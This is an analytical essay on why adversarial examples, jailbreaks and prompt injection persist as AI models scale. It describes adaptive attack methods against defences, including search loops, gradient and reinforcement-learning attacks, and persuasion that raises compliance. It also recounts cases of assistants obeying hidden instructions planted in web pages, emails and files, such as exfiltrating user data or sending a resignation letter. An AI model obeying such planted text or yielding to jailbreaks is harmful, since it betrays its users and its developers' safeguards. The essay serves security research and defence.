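# Adaptive attackers, scale, and what lasting AI vulnerabilities show about alignment

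## Three kinds of attack that larger models have not ended

Adversarial examples, jailbreaks and prompt injection all make an AI model misbehave by controlling its input. An adversarial example is an input altered, often imperceptibly, to make a model get it wrong. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. In prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material a model reads, and the model follows them. Adversarial examples in their modern form date from 2013, and the other two attacks became familiar through the chatbots of the early 2020s. Models have since grown far larger and more capable, but all three attacks still work at least some of the time.

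More than ten years of effort has not stopped image classifiers from making absurd mistakes on doctored pictures, possibly because people keep inventing new attacks. Giving a powerful model good goals is a task with no such opponent, so the failure with classifiers may not mean that developers have little hope of succeeding at it.

### Training and scale

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, and its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that nobody sets by hand. In the first stage of training, the developer has the model predict the next word at each point in a huge collection of text, and adjusts the parameters slightly each time to make the correct word more probable. The resulting model is good at continuing text but rather poor as an assistant. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and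 colleagues (2023) give two reasons for this. Internet text contains few instructions paired with answers, so the model does not reliably do what a user asks. The model also reproduces the bias and abuse in its training text.

A second stage of training deals with both problems. In instruction tuning, the developer trains the model further on tasks phrased as instructions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. The model learns to refuse requests during this stage. The training changes what the model tends to do with its knowledge more than it removes the knowledge, so a jailbreak can still draw that knowledge out.

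Scale means growth in a model's parameters, training data and training compute, and the general ability that comes with it.

### A cat, an insult and a page about bins

The standard example of an adversarial image is a photograph of a tabby cat in *Fooling Neural Networks in the Physical World with 3D Adversarial Objects* (2017), by labsix, a student-run group at MIT. The students altered the photograph so that InceptionV3, an image classifier from Google, labelled it guacamole, although a person could still plainly see a cat. When the image was rotated slightly, the classifier labelled it correctly again. Some researchers had taken such fragility to mean that adversarial examples posed no danger outside the laboratory. In response, labsix designed alterations that survived a change of angle, and 3D-printed a turtle that the same classifier labelled a rifle from every viewpoint.

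Here the attacker supplies the picture and the victim relies on the label. Mihai's *Can You Tell Cats Apart from Guacamole?* gives the example of a self-driving car that reads a doctored stop sign as a yield sign.

Four years before the cat, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) discovered the effect in deep neural networks and named it in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took an image *x* that the network *f* classified correctly, picked a wrong label *l*, and looked for the smallest change *r* to the pixels such that *f*(*x* + *r*) = *l*, while keeping every pixel within its permitted range. Finding the exact minimum is hard, so they approximated it. For every network they studied and every image they tried, they found a misclassified version that a person could hardly tell from the original. In one set of examples, they got AlexNet, a leading image network of the time,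 to label a series of unrelated pictures "ostrich", with an average distortion of about 0.0065 on a scale where a pixel runs from 0 to 1.

Tailored distortions did far more damage than random noise. On handwritten digits, a network was still right about half the time when noise made the images barely readable, but tailored distortions less than a tenth as strong reduced its accuracy to zero. Szegedy and colleagues found that images tailored to one digit-reading network also caused errors in differently built ones, at rates from 2% to 87% depending on the pair. An attacker might therefore develop the images on one network and use them against another.

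Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper by researchers at the AI company Anthropic and at ETH Zurich, mention that people were already attacking classifiers such as spam filters in 2004. They also judge that resistance to small pixel changes, which the field regards as a toy problem, remains largely unsolved. Pixel changes can now also bypass the safeguards of models that read both images and text, as Zimmerman (2026) describes in *FIU researchers reveal how altered images can bypass AI safeguards*. The models tested were small, of the kind a business might use for accounting or customer service, so the work is weak evidence about the largest ones.

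A mild jailbreak is getting a chatbot to call you a jerk, which chatbots tend to decline to do. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, told Knowledge at Wharton that a model complied 28% of the time when asked outright, and about half the time when the user first said how impressive it was compared with other models. In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tried classic persuasion techniques, such as appeals to authority, on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Its compliance with requests it should have refused rose from 33.3% to 72.0%.

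That model was already old when the study came out, but persuasion also raised compliance in newer models that reason at length before answering. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, the same team (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) found this effect across 126,000 conversations with Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested two stronger models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, with automated attacks covering 7,826 harmful requests, and both resisted most of them, but not all.

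In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. The victims are the developer whose rule the user gets around and anyone the output harms. An insult harms nobody else, but help in breaking into computers could harm a great many people. Anthropic therefore grades jailbreaks by severity, from those that unlock only minor misbehaviour to those that unlock a wide range of dangerous output. Kumari, in *Explained*, a newspaper explainer from November 2026, traces the weakness to a tension in training. Developers train a model to follow instructions but also to refuse some of them, and a jailbreak presents a forbidden request as a permitted one, for instance as a part in a role-play.

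In prompt injection, the attacker acts from outside the conversation by placing instructions in material the model reads. *Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) describes a fake council web page that told human visitors the collection days for their bins and the price of the service, £52 a year. The page also carried six instructions for any AI assistant reading it, most of them invisible to a person, including one to report that the service was free. Four of the six reached the model as ordinary page text, in the same stream as the price and the collection days. Such attacks are hard to prevent because the assistant has to read the page to do its job, and nothing in the form of the text distinguishes what it should report from what it should obey.

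Here the attacker is the author of the page, and the victim is the user, who only asked about the bins. Carlini and colleagues likewise attribute jailbreaks to a malicious user and prompt injection to a malicious third party. They add that a jailbreaker doesn't need stealth, whereas someone planting instructions may have to keep the user from noticing.

The paper that introduced the attack in this indirect form, *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), came with a demonstration, *Turning Bing Chat into a Data Pirate*. Invisible text on an open web page made Microsoft's chatbot try to get personal information from the user and pass it on. More recently, Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, gave two assistants, Claude and Codex, an algebra quiz with five printed questions and a sixth that existed only in the file's hidden text. Both solved the sixth, but remarked that it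 was not on the printed page. They ignored several other planted requests, including one to identify themselves. Howard ran each assistant only once on each version of the quiz, so the results show that this can happen but not how often.

A public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models gives a rough idea of how often indirect prompt injection succeeds. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that every model failed against some attempts, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. People have also tried the attack outside competitions, not always successfully. In *Mitigating The Risks Of Prompt Injection*, Smith (2026) describes how lawyers in Brazil hid an instruction to a court's AI system, which blocked it, and how a claimant in Connecticut lost his electronic filing privileges after hiding text that told any AI reader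 to side with him.

### Problems that did shrink

Other weaknesses of language models disappeared, or nearly did, as the models grew. Early models lost track partway through a sentence or contradicted themselves within a paragraph, but by 2026 leading models rarely make even grammatical mistakes. Simple common-sense questions once separated people from machines quite sharply, but no longer do. One such question is what "it" refers to in "the trophy did not fit in the suitcase because it was too big", which requires knowing something about trophies and suitcases. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues already listed question answering, translation and summarising among the common uses of abilities that had come with scale.

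Howard's quiz contains the two kinds of problem. Both assistants got the algebra right, including on the sixth question, but they were wrong about whose questions they were supposed to answer.

People who want a model to misbehave look for new attacks when the old ones stop working. English grammar and common-sense questions, by contrast, don't get harder because models have mastered them. Test-makers do write harder questions when the old ones become too easy, but models can still answer the old ones.

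### The argument

In all three problems, a model faces an attacker who can study its defences and change the attack when it fails. Better models and more computing also help the attacker find attacks. So larger models alone are no reason to expect the attacks to end, and it is no surprise that they have lasted. Their persistence may therefore be little evidence about goal alignment.

Goal alignment here means that the model itself is disposed to pursue what its developers intend, with no attacker assumed. A model can have this property and still be vulnerable to attack. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a test in which a user asked the company's web-browsing assistant for an out-of-office reply. The assistant came upon a planted email and sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation instead. An assistant thoroughly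 disposed to serve its user could make that mistake if it took the email's instructions for the user's own. A model could also withstand every jailbreak anyone tried and still pursue something its developers never wanted when no attacker was present. The word "alignment" on its own often covers both properties. Carlini and colleagues use the term "adversarial alignment" when they ask whether a model keeps to its developers' aims under attack.

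The same OpenAI post supports the first two steps of the argument. The company expects attackers to keep adapting, and thinks prompt injection, like online scams, is unlikely ever to be fully solved. It has also built an automated attacker from its own models to find weaknesses before outsiders do, and notes that this attacker becomes more capable as the underlying models improve. But OpenAI uses the automated attacker for defence, by training its assistant on the attacks that succeed. It hopes that this training, along with a view of the assistant's reasoning that outsiders lack, will keep it ahead. Progress therefore helps both sides, and the fact that attackers benefit does not show which side gains more.

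The argument also contains a claim about causes, that these problems last because attackers adapt, and a claim about evidence, that their persistence is weak evidence about goal alignment. The two need separate treatment because either could be true without the other.

Even if jailbreaks persist only because people keep devising them, we might still learn something about a model from one that works. If a compliment is enough to double the rate at which the model breaks a rule, perhaps the rule never had much influence on it, and that would be evidence about the model's goals no matter who wrote the compliment.

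The claim about causes could instead be wrong. Szegedy and colleagues thought that neural networks have "intrinsic blind spots", connected in a non-obvious way to the data they learn from. If so, attackers find flaws rather than create them, and the attacks have lasted because the way networks learn keeps producing such flaws. This would make persistence more worrying, since developers rely on the same kind of learning to instil goals. The claim about evidence might still hold if the blind spots affect what a model can recognise, such as a cat or the true source of an instruction, but not what it is disposed to do.

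## Average failure, worst-case failure and the attacker who adapts

A model can handle a billion ordinary requests correctly and still fail whenever someone attacks it. Whether it is reliable depends on how we measure failure, and people who debate lasting vulnerability often switch between measures without saying so.

### Two ways to count failures

Let *F*(*x*) be 1 if a model fails on the input *x*, and 0 if it doesn't. Average-case failure is how often the model fails on inputs from ordinary use:

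average-case failure = E[*F*(*x*)], with *x* drawn from ordinary use

The E stands for expectation, the average over many draws. A tester can easily estimate it by counting the mistakes on a few hundred or a few thousand ordinary inputs.

Worst-case failure is whether the model fails on the worst input the attacker may use. If *T* is the set of those inputs, then

worst-case failure = max *F*(*x*), over every *x* in *T*

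The maximum is 1 if even one input in *T* makes the model fail, however unlikely anyone is to type it by accident. A developer could cut the average a thousandfold and leave the maximum at 1.

The set *T* comes from the threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows, may change and can spend. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, treat the threat model as part of the defence, because without one nobody could say what would prove the defence wrong. With images, the attacker may usually change each pixel only slightly. Researchers then average over pictures but take the worst change to each one:

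E[max *L*(*f*(*x*′), *y*)], over every *x*′ within a distance *ε* of *x*

Here *x* is an ordinary picture with the correct label *y*, *f*(*x*′) is the model's answer to the altered picture, *L* measures how wrong that answer is, and *ε* is the limit on the change. The two counts can differ greatly. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, trained a standard network that labelled 95% of the ordinary photographs in a well-known test set correctly. Some networks with published defences labelled none of the photographs in that set correctly once the attacker could shift each pixel by about 3% of its range.

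Finding the exact maximum is usually infeasible. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) point out that the problem is NP-hard in most practical cases, so no known method solves it quickly for every large network. Researchers can only bound it from above and below. A successful attack shows that the worst case is at least that bad, and a mathematical certificate, where one exists, shows that it is no worse than some bound. A failed attack shows rather little, since a better attacker might have succeeded.

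*T* and *F* are both harder to define for language models. The attacker can write almost any text, and people disagree about which answers are harmful. Testers usually leave that judgement to other models, which can count failed attacks as successes. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* used a panel of five models to check the apparent successes of one automated attack on Opus 4.8, and the panel confirmed only 15.5% of them.

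### A one-in-a-million failure

We can use an average failure rate to estimate how likely an attacker who tries things at random is to succeed. If a fraction *p* of attempts succeeds and the attempts are independent, then *n* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is one in a million, an attacker has a 0.1% chance of success after a thousand attempts, 63% after a million and 95% after three million. Few people would type a million prompts, but a program can send them if nobody stops it. If the developer makes the failure ten times rarer, a random attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success, so better average behaviour does protect against this attacker.

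Random testing is also unlikely to find rare failures. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, so the tester would almost certainly conclude that the system never fails.

Measured attacks follow the formula only roughly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan in which strong prompt injections succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. Starting from 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% within ten attempts and 99% within a hundred.

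The likely reason is that some targets are much harder than others. Suppose half of all targets are unbreakable and the other half break on 2% of attempts. The average rate is 1%, so the formula gives near-certain success after a thousand attempts, but the attacker can never break more than half of the targets. Any such variation in difficulty makes the true success rate over repeated attempts lower than the formula predicts. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 with an automated attacker that made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios, and 0.56% of attempts succeeded. If the scenarios had all been equally hard, the attacker should have succeeded at least once in about 27 of them, but it did so in 13.

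Several papers have tried to determine how the success rate of "best-of-N" attacks, in which an attacker makes many random variations on a request and keeps the first that works, grows with the number of attempts. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) fitted a power law, in which success keeps rising slowly with more attempts, and used it to forecast results from a tenth of the samples. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the curve is a clean power law, and treats it as well established that averaging over unequal success rates produces curves of roughly this kind. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that the published figures describe an attacker's chances only if something in the prompt or the target varies between attempts. If a model always gives the same answer to the same text, sending that text a million times is no more useful to the attacker than sending it once.

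But a serious attacker doesn't search at random. A combination lock with six dials has a million settings, so a blind guess has a one-in-a-million chance of opening it. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, a thief can set the dials one at a time and needs at most sixty tries. The average failure rate is still one in a million, because only one setting opens the lock.

Neural networks often give away clues like the click. An attacker who has an image classifier's parameters can calculate whether making each pixel lighter or darker would increase the error, change the pixels slightly in those directions, and repeat. This is why Szegedy and colleagues' tailored distortions did so much more damage than much stronger random noise. With a chatbot, the clue may be only the wording of a refusal, which is less informative but can still help the attacker choose what to try next. Making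 a failure rarer in ordinary use may do little to stop such an attacker, because the effort needed depends more on how good the clues are than on *p*.

### What "adversarial" can mean

Researchers use the word "adversarial" for at least three things. Sometimes they mean only the maximum in the formula above. The model and the set *T* are fixed, so the worst input is too, and it exists whether or not anyone looks for it. An engineer might want to know about it without expecting an attack, for instance to make sure a car can cope with whatever the weather does to a road sign.

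The word can also describe an attack fitted to one particular defence. The defender commits to a design first, and the attacker studies it before attacking. A static test reverses this order. It uses a fixed set of attacks prepared without regard to the defence, often against older models, and the defender may have seen all of them before building anything. A low score then shows that the defence stops those attacks, but it is weak evidence about the maximum over *T*.

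Adversarial training, which means training a model on attacks made against it, tries to build the attacker's reply into the training. Ordinary training looks for the parameters with the lowest average error. The strongest form of adversarial training looks for the parameters with the lowest average of the *worst* error:

minimise, over the parameters, E[max *L*(*f*(*x*′), *y*)]

At each step the developer attacks the current version of the model, trains it on the results, and then attacks the new version.

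Finally, "adversarial" can refer to a contest that goes on for years, in which attackers gain skill, tools and computing power. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), refers to such a contest when it describes real attackers who "continuously seek out new attacks".

The claim that attacks have lasted because attackers keep up with defenders is about this long contest, so evidence for the other two meanings doesn't automatically support it. For example, a model may have a bad input that nobody has found, and a ten-year-old method may break a new defence.

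### Kerckhoffs's principle

An attacker has to know something about a defence to fit an attack to it. Security researchers normally assume that the attacker knows how the whole system works. This is Kerckhoffs's principle, after Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy captured everything except the key. A defence that works only while its design is secret may fail all at once when the design leaks, and its owner may not find out for some time.

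The principle does allow some secrets. Carlini and colleagues say the defender must be able to replace the secret easily if it leaks, and an attacker must not be able to work it out by querying the system. An encryption key meets both conditions. So do random numbers that the system draws afresh for every input, provided the defence still works when the attacker knows how the system draws them. But if the system adds one fixed set of random numbers to all its outputs, the attacker can find those numbers by subtracting the expected output from the actual one.

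The assumption is rather harsh for a commercial chatbot. Anthropic calls its own adaptive tests deliberately permissive, because the attacker can practise on the test scenarios and gets many attempts at each. Outside the laboratory, attackers usually don't know the details of the system, and each failed attempt makes them more likely to be noticed. Testing under Kerckhoffs's principle shows how strong a defence is by itself, but doesn't predict how often people will get past it in practice.

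### Broken defences for image classifiers

Work on image classifiers shows how much the attacker's knowledge can matter. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten methods for detecting doctored pictures and got past all of them. One method caught 98.5% of doctored handwritten digits when the attacker didn't know it was there. When the attacker knew the detector and its parameters, the attack succeeded every time, and the pictures needed only about 10% more distortion than before.

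A year later Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences from a single leading conference, all of which were supposed to hold against an attacker with full access. Seven worked by obscuring the information an attacker uses to find inputs that fool the model. Some added a processing step that made it impossible to calculate which way to change a pixel. The bad inputs still existed, and an attacker could find them by replacing that step with a smooth approximation. Other defences relied on randomness, which an attacker could overcome by averaging over many random draws. Using a technique suited to each kind of obstacle, the researchers defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) described the general mistake in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. A weak attack measures only a stand-in for the worst case,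 and a developer who optimises for that stand-in may just make the model's flaws harder to see.

After that, most researchers tested their defences with adaptive attacks. Almost none had done so in 2017 and about a third did in 2018. By 2020 nearly all did, but it did not help much. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen more defences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. Many of the original tests had reused an adaptive attack designed for an earlier defence without refitting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can fully automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own.

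Tramèr and colleagues needed only well-known techniques, applied with more care. Most of these defences had never worked, and a better test would have shown it on the day they came out. So this record isn't quite the arms race it is often described as. The failures are good evidence that fitted attacks beat static ones and that people overrate their own defences, but much weaker evidence that attackers have lasted by improving.

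Not every defence failed. Athalye and colleagues could not disprove what its designers claimed for one form of adversarial training, which still classified 47% of the test photographs correctly under attack, about half the accuracy of an ordinary network on unaltered photographs. They left out two defences that came with mathematical proofs.

### The Attacker Moves Second

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, concluded that researchers were repeating this mistake with language models, if anything in a worse form. In most papers on jailbreaks and prompt injection, researchers tested their defences on a fixed list of old prompts, or with a general-purpose attack they had not adjusted to the defence being tested. Some of Nasr's team work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose models such defences are meant to protect.

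They attacked twelve defences, which fall into four groups:

- Three change the prompt. Spotlighting marks off the trusted text and tells the model to pay attention to it, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, and RPO adds wording that a computer has optimised to prevent harmful answers.
- Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
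- Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are separate filters that try to recognise an attack.
- Data Sentinel and MELON rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know, such as a hidden test that the model will fail if planted text has taken it over.

All the attacks used the same loop. The attacker proposes candidate texts, scores how well each one worked, and uses the best to write the next batch. The team ran this loop in four ways. Gradient attacks use the model's internal numbers to choose which words to change. In reinforcement learning, rewards for success train an attacking model to get better at attacking that particular defence. In the search attack, a language model rewrites the most successful earlier attempts. In the fourth, more than 500 people wrote attacks in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. For each defence, the researchers picked the methods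 they thought most likely to work.

The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defenses, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. Static attacks had succeeded against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching as little as 1% of the time, but the search attack beat both more than 95% of the time. The success rate against MetaSecAlign rose from 2% to 96%. The reinforcement learning attack beat Circuit Breakers on every request. PIGuard did best among the filters, but the search attack still got past it 71% of the time.

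MELON runs the model a second time with a harmless dummy request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the model tries to take the same actions anyway. The search attack beat it 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how it worked, and 95% of the time when the attacker did. Secrecy therefore gave some protection but not much, which illustrates Kerckhoffs's principle that a system's security shouldn't depend on keeping its design secret.

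The detailed results are less uniform than the headline. *The Attacker Moves Second* compares one fixed attack with the search attack on several models, and two of these differ a good deal:

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
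| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack had a 0% success rate against GPT-5 Mini even with no defence, so the static test could not show whether any defence helped. GPT-5 Mini was also the model most resistant to the search. The researchers expect that a bigger budget would break it too, which is plausible, but they did not show it.

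Success rates also don't show how much work an attack takes. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro without a defence, the search typically needed 13 queries to find an attack that worked. With PIGuard it needed 46, and it sometimes found nothing within the limit of 800. The filter also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the assistant completed from 74% to 39%. Nasr and colleagues deliberately set the attacker's effort aside. They wanted to know whether a defence can hold at all, and they don't accept one as secure if a few days on rented computers would break it. That is a reasonable standard for a claim of security, but the extra work might well matter to a business that only has to be a less attractive target than others.

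The human contestants beat every challenge, including those with defences that nobody had told them about. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attack tried, at least one person succeeded each time, while the search succeeded on 69%. This comparison slightly favours the people, because up to several hundred of them attacked each scenario and the search ran only once. Three contestants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them broke 75%, and the other two broke fewer than the search did.

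Two things limit how far the result generalises. First, the search experiments left out defences that make the assistant plan its actions before it reads any untrusted text, because injected text cannot change the plan and the attack would have failed in most of the chosen scenarios. Such designs suit only some tasks, but their absence means the twelve defences tested don't represent everything a defender could do. Second, as with the image defences, the attackers mostly used old ideas, and the researchers noticed no completely new strategy among the attacks the search found.

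Other teams have got similar results with different defences. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) bypassed all eight defences they tested, with success rates above 50% against each.

### Static and adaptive tests of newer models

The same gap between static and adaptive tests appears when the target is a model without added defences. In CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), the strongest existing attack hijacked an assistant built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed attacks specifically for that model, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time on tasks held back for testing.

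Both numbers are lower for more recent, stronger models, but a gap remains. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* tried fixed disguises, such as putting the request in code, about 47,000 times each on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. These worked 0.17% of the time on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. An adaptive search, which rewrote its prompts after seeing the replies, succeeded on 8.5% and 5.0% of the requests. The comparison somewhat overstates the search's advantage, because a whole search counts as one attempt while each disguise counts separately. But even if each of the 80 successful disguises against Opus 4.8 had unlocked a different request, they would have unlocked only about 1% of the 7,826 requests.

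In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) measured how attack success changes as an attacker keeps trying. They wrote 21 scenarios in which a model has a job to do and an attacker controls some of the text it reads. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender, in 945 contests of up to 15 rounds. The attacker remembered earlier rounds, but the defender did not. In the first round, attacks succeeded 0% of the time against Opus and GPT-5.4 and 1% against Gemini. By round 15, the figures had reached 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8% respectively, and they were still rising. Jain and colleagues presented an earlier version of the results at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, with a slightly higher range of 8.3% to 19.0%.

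Those numbers alone don't show that adapting helped. With a 1% chance on each round, 15 independent tries would succeed at least once about 14% of the time, which is not far from the result for Gemini. Jain and colleagues also adjusted the scenarios in advance so that attacks could emerge over several rounds. Their smaller experiment on three scenarios is more convincing. It compared an attacker that could see its earlier attempts and the replies with one that could not, and gave each 15 tries. The attacker with a memory succeeded in 13 of 36 contests, and the one without succeeded in none.

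They also recorded 62 successful attacks and replayed them. An attack worked again 67% of the time against the model it had originally beaten, but only 12% of the time against the other models. This helps explain why static tests look so reassuring, since a list of old attacks consists largely of texts fitted to a different model. However, CAISI found in the 2026 competition that attacks that beat the more resistant models were particularly likely to beat the weaker ones too, though the reverse did not hold.

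Even tests called "adaptive" can miss a lot. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) describes a study of 15 commercial models by the technology company Cisco. Most were easier to break over a whole conversation than with a single message. For Gemini 3 Pro, for example, the attack success rate rose from about 18% to 73%. But Amazon's three Nova models were harder to break over a conversation. An attacker could always open a conversation with the best single message, so extra turns can't lower the true worst-case success rate. Presumably the conversational attacks didn't include the single messages that worked best on Nova.

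The coding test of Claude Opus 5 has a similar gap. Anthropic warns against relying on fixed lists of attacks, and a fixed list of strong attacks did give a lower success rate than the automated attacker, at 2.0% within 15 attempts. The automated attacker broke 13 of the 40 coding scenarios, but it had trained on earlier models and nobody refitted it to Opus 5. An attacker fitted to Opus 5 would probably have done better, though these results don't show by how much.

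Defenders can also adapt during an attack, but most of these tests don't let them. When Jain and colleagues let the defending model remember earlier rounds, the attacker's success rate on three scenarios fell from 57% to 31%, and to 15% when they also rewrote the attacker's instructions to suit a continuing conversation. An attacker can often get around the defender's memory by opening a new session for each attempt, unless the company running the model links the sessions.

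## Whether persistence follows from the definition

If attackers get better whenever defenders do, it may seem obvious that attacks will last, whatever anyone measures. But a lot depends on how much better each side gets. Here is the argument with its premises written out:

1. In each of the three problems the attacker is adaptive: they study the defence before attacking, and revise the attack when it fails.
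2. Growth in scale helps this attacker as well as the defender.
3. Nothing ensures that it helps the defender more.
4. So growth in scale alone does not guarantee that the problem will end.

This conclusion is weak, and it doesn't imply the much stronger one that the problem *must* last however large models become. That would follow if attackers started ahead and growth always helped them at least as much as it helped defenders, but an adaptive attacker need not have either advantage. For example, a program can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so an opponent who studied it for a century could still do no better than draw. Cryptography is a more serious contest between attackers and defenders, and its record is more complicated.

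The weak conclusion, that scale is not guaranteed to fix these vulnerabilities, is still interesting because attackers improve too, so a defender can get better every year and still fall behind. Scale was not guaranteed to fix models' grammar either, but the rules of grammar don't change as models improve.

### What an attacker has by definition

An adaptive attacker knows how the defence works and acts after the defender has committed to it. This definition doesn't require any particular amount of money, computing power or skill, or that these grow over time. A retired teacher who uses the same old laptop every evening to look for holes in the latest chatbot is an adaptive attacker. So the claim that scale helps attackers does not follow from the definition.

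The definition of a jailbreak also doesn't quite require an adaptive attacker. Flattering a chatbot into breaking a rule is a jailbreak even if the attacker hasn't studied the model. The assumption that attackers adapt comes from the standard security researchers use to judge defences. It is a good standard, but a business whose only attackers copy old prompts from the internet might reasonably consider its problem solved once such static attacks stop working.

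There is good evidence that scale helps attackers. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 pairings of an attacking language model with a target model. They first removed the attacking models' tendency to refuse, then had them use four methods that imitate human testers, with tricks such as role-play and emotional appeals. An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Scores in subjects such as psychology and philosophy predicted success better than scores in science and mathematics. Many capable models are free to download, so attackers also gain from progress in the field.

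That leaves the question of which side gains more.

### A model with two exponents

Let *s* be scale relative to today, so that *s* = 10 after tenfold growth. Suppose the cost of finding a working attack grows as *s*ᵃ and the attacker's budget grows as *s*ᵇ. Then

cost ÷ budget = *k* × *s*ᵃ⁻ᵇ

where *k* is the share of the budget that an attack costs today. If *b* exceeds *a*, attacks become relatively cheaper as models grow. If *a* exceeds *b*, they become dearer. The table gives the ratio for an attack that costs the attacker's whole budget today (*k* = 1), when the budget grows in step with scale (*b* = 1):

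| Growth in scale | *a* = 0.8 | *a* = 1 | *a* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.63 | 1 | 1.58 |
| 1,000 times | 0.25 | 1 | 3.98 |
| 1,000,000 times | 0.06 | 1 | 15.8 |

The attacker is adaptive in every column. The definition doesn't fix either exponent, so we can't use it to work out which column describes the world.

There are reasons to expect both exponents to be above zero. An attacker usually has to run the model many times to find an attack, and larger models cost more to run. But computing keeps getting cheaper, and a more capable model is worth more to anyone who can take control of it. *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?* (Gleave, 2024), a talk from the non-profit research group FAR.AI, suggested that these effects roughly cancel out, because bigger models are both harder and more valuable to exploit. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues,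 2025) found that attackers gained when both sides doubled their computing, though the trend with model size could eventually reverse this.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) makes a similar comparison from the defender's side. The effort needed to hold a model to a fixed safety target grows as one power of its size, the developer's budget grows as another, and defence gets relatively easier if the budget has the larger exponent. Canale treats the exponent for effort as specific to a particular risk, training method and test, which seems right for the effort an attack takes too. A better training method or a better attack could change *a*.

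Even exponents that favour the defender might take a very long time to matter. Suppose *a* = 1.2 and *b* = 1, but an attack today uses only a thousandth of the attacker's budget. Scale would have to grow by a factor of 10¹⁵ before an attack used the whole budget. If an attack uses a tenth of the budget today, growth by a factor of 100,000 would be enough. Attacks have survived large gains in scale so far, but this is compatible with exponents that will eventually end them.

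The model also includes only one kind of attack, whereas a real attacker picks whichever kind takes the least effort. In the long run, that will be the kind whose required effort grows most slowly with *s*. For example, if the effort for gibberish prompts grows as *s* to the power 1.2, and persuasion takes a hundred times more effort today but grows only as *s* to the power 0.5, persuasion becomes the easier attack once *s* has grown about 700-fold. A developer who measured only gibberish prompts would think the problem was going away.

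People disagree about which kinds of attack are likely to last. *A frame for thinking about adversarial attacks vs jailbreaks*, a short forum post, separates attacks that exploit gaps in training from attacks that exploit a model's particular internal machinery. In the first kind, a user might ask for help building a bomb and say that someone will kill them otherwise. The developer's training examples may never have settled what the model should do then, but more data should steadily fill such gaps. It is less clear whether more data helps against the second kind, such as gibberish that happens to push the model's internal calculations in a bad direction.

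Gleave leans nearly the opposite way, though both views are guesses. He thinks developers could get rid of the gibberish attacks with enough adversarial training, but that some kinds of social manipulation might work better on more capable models, because those models pick up more accidental patterns from their data.

### When equal growth changes sides

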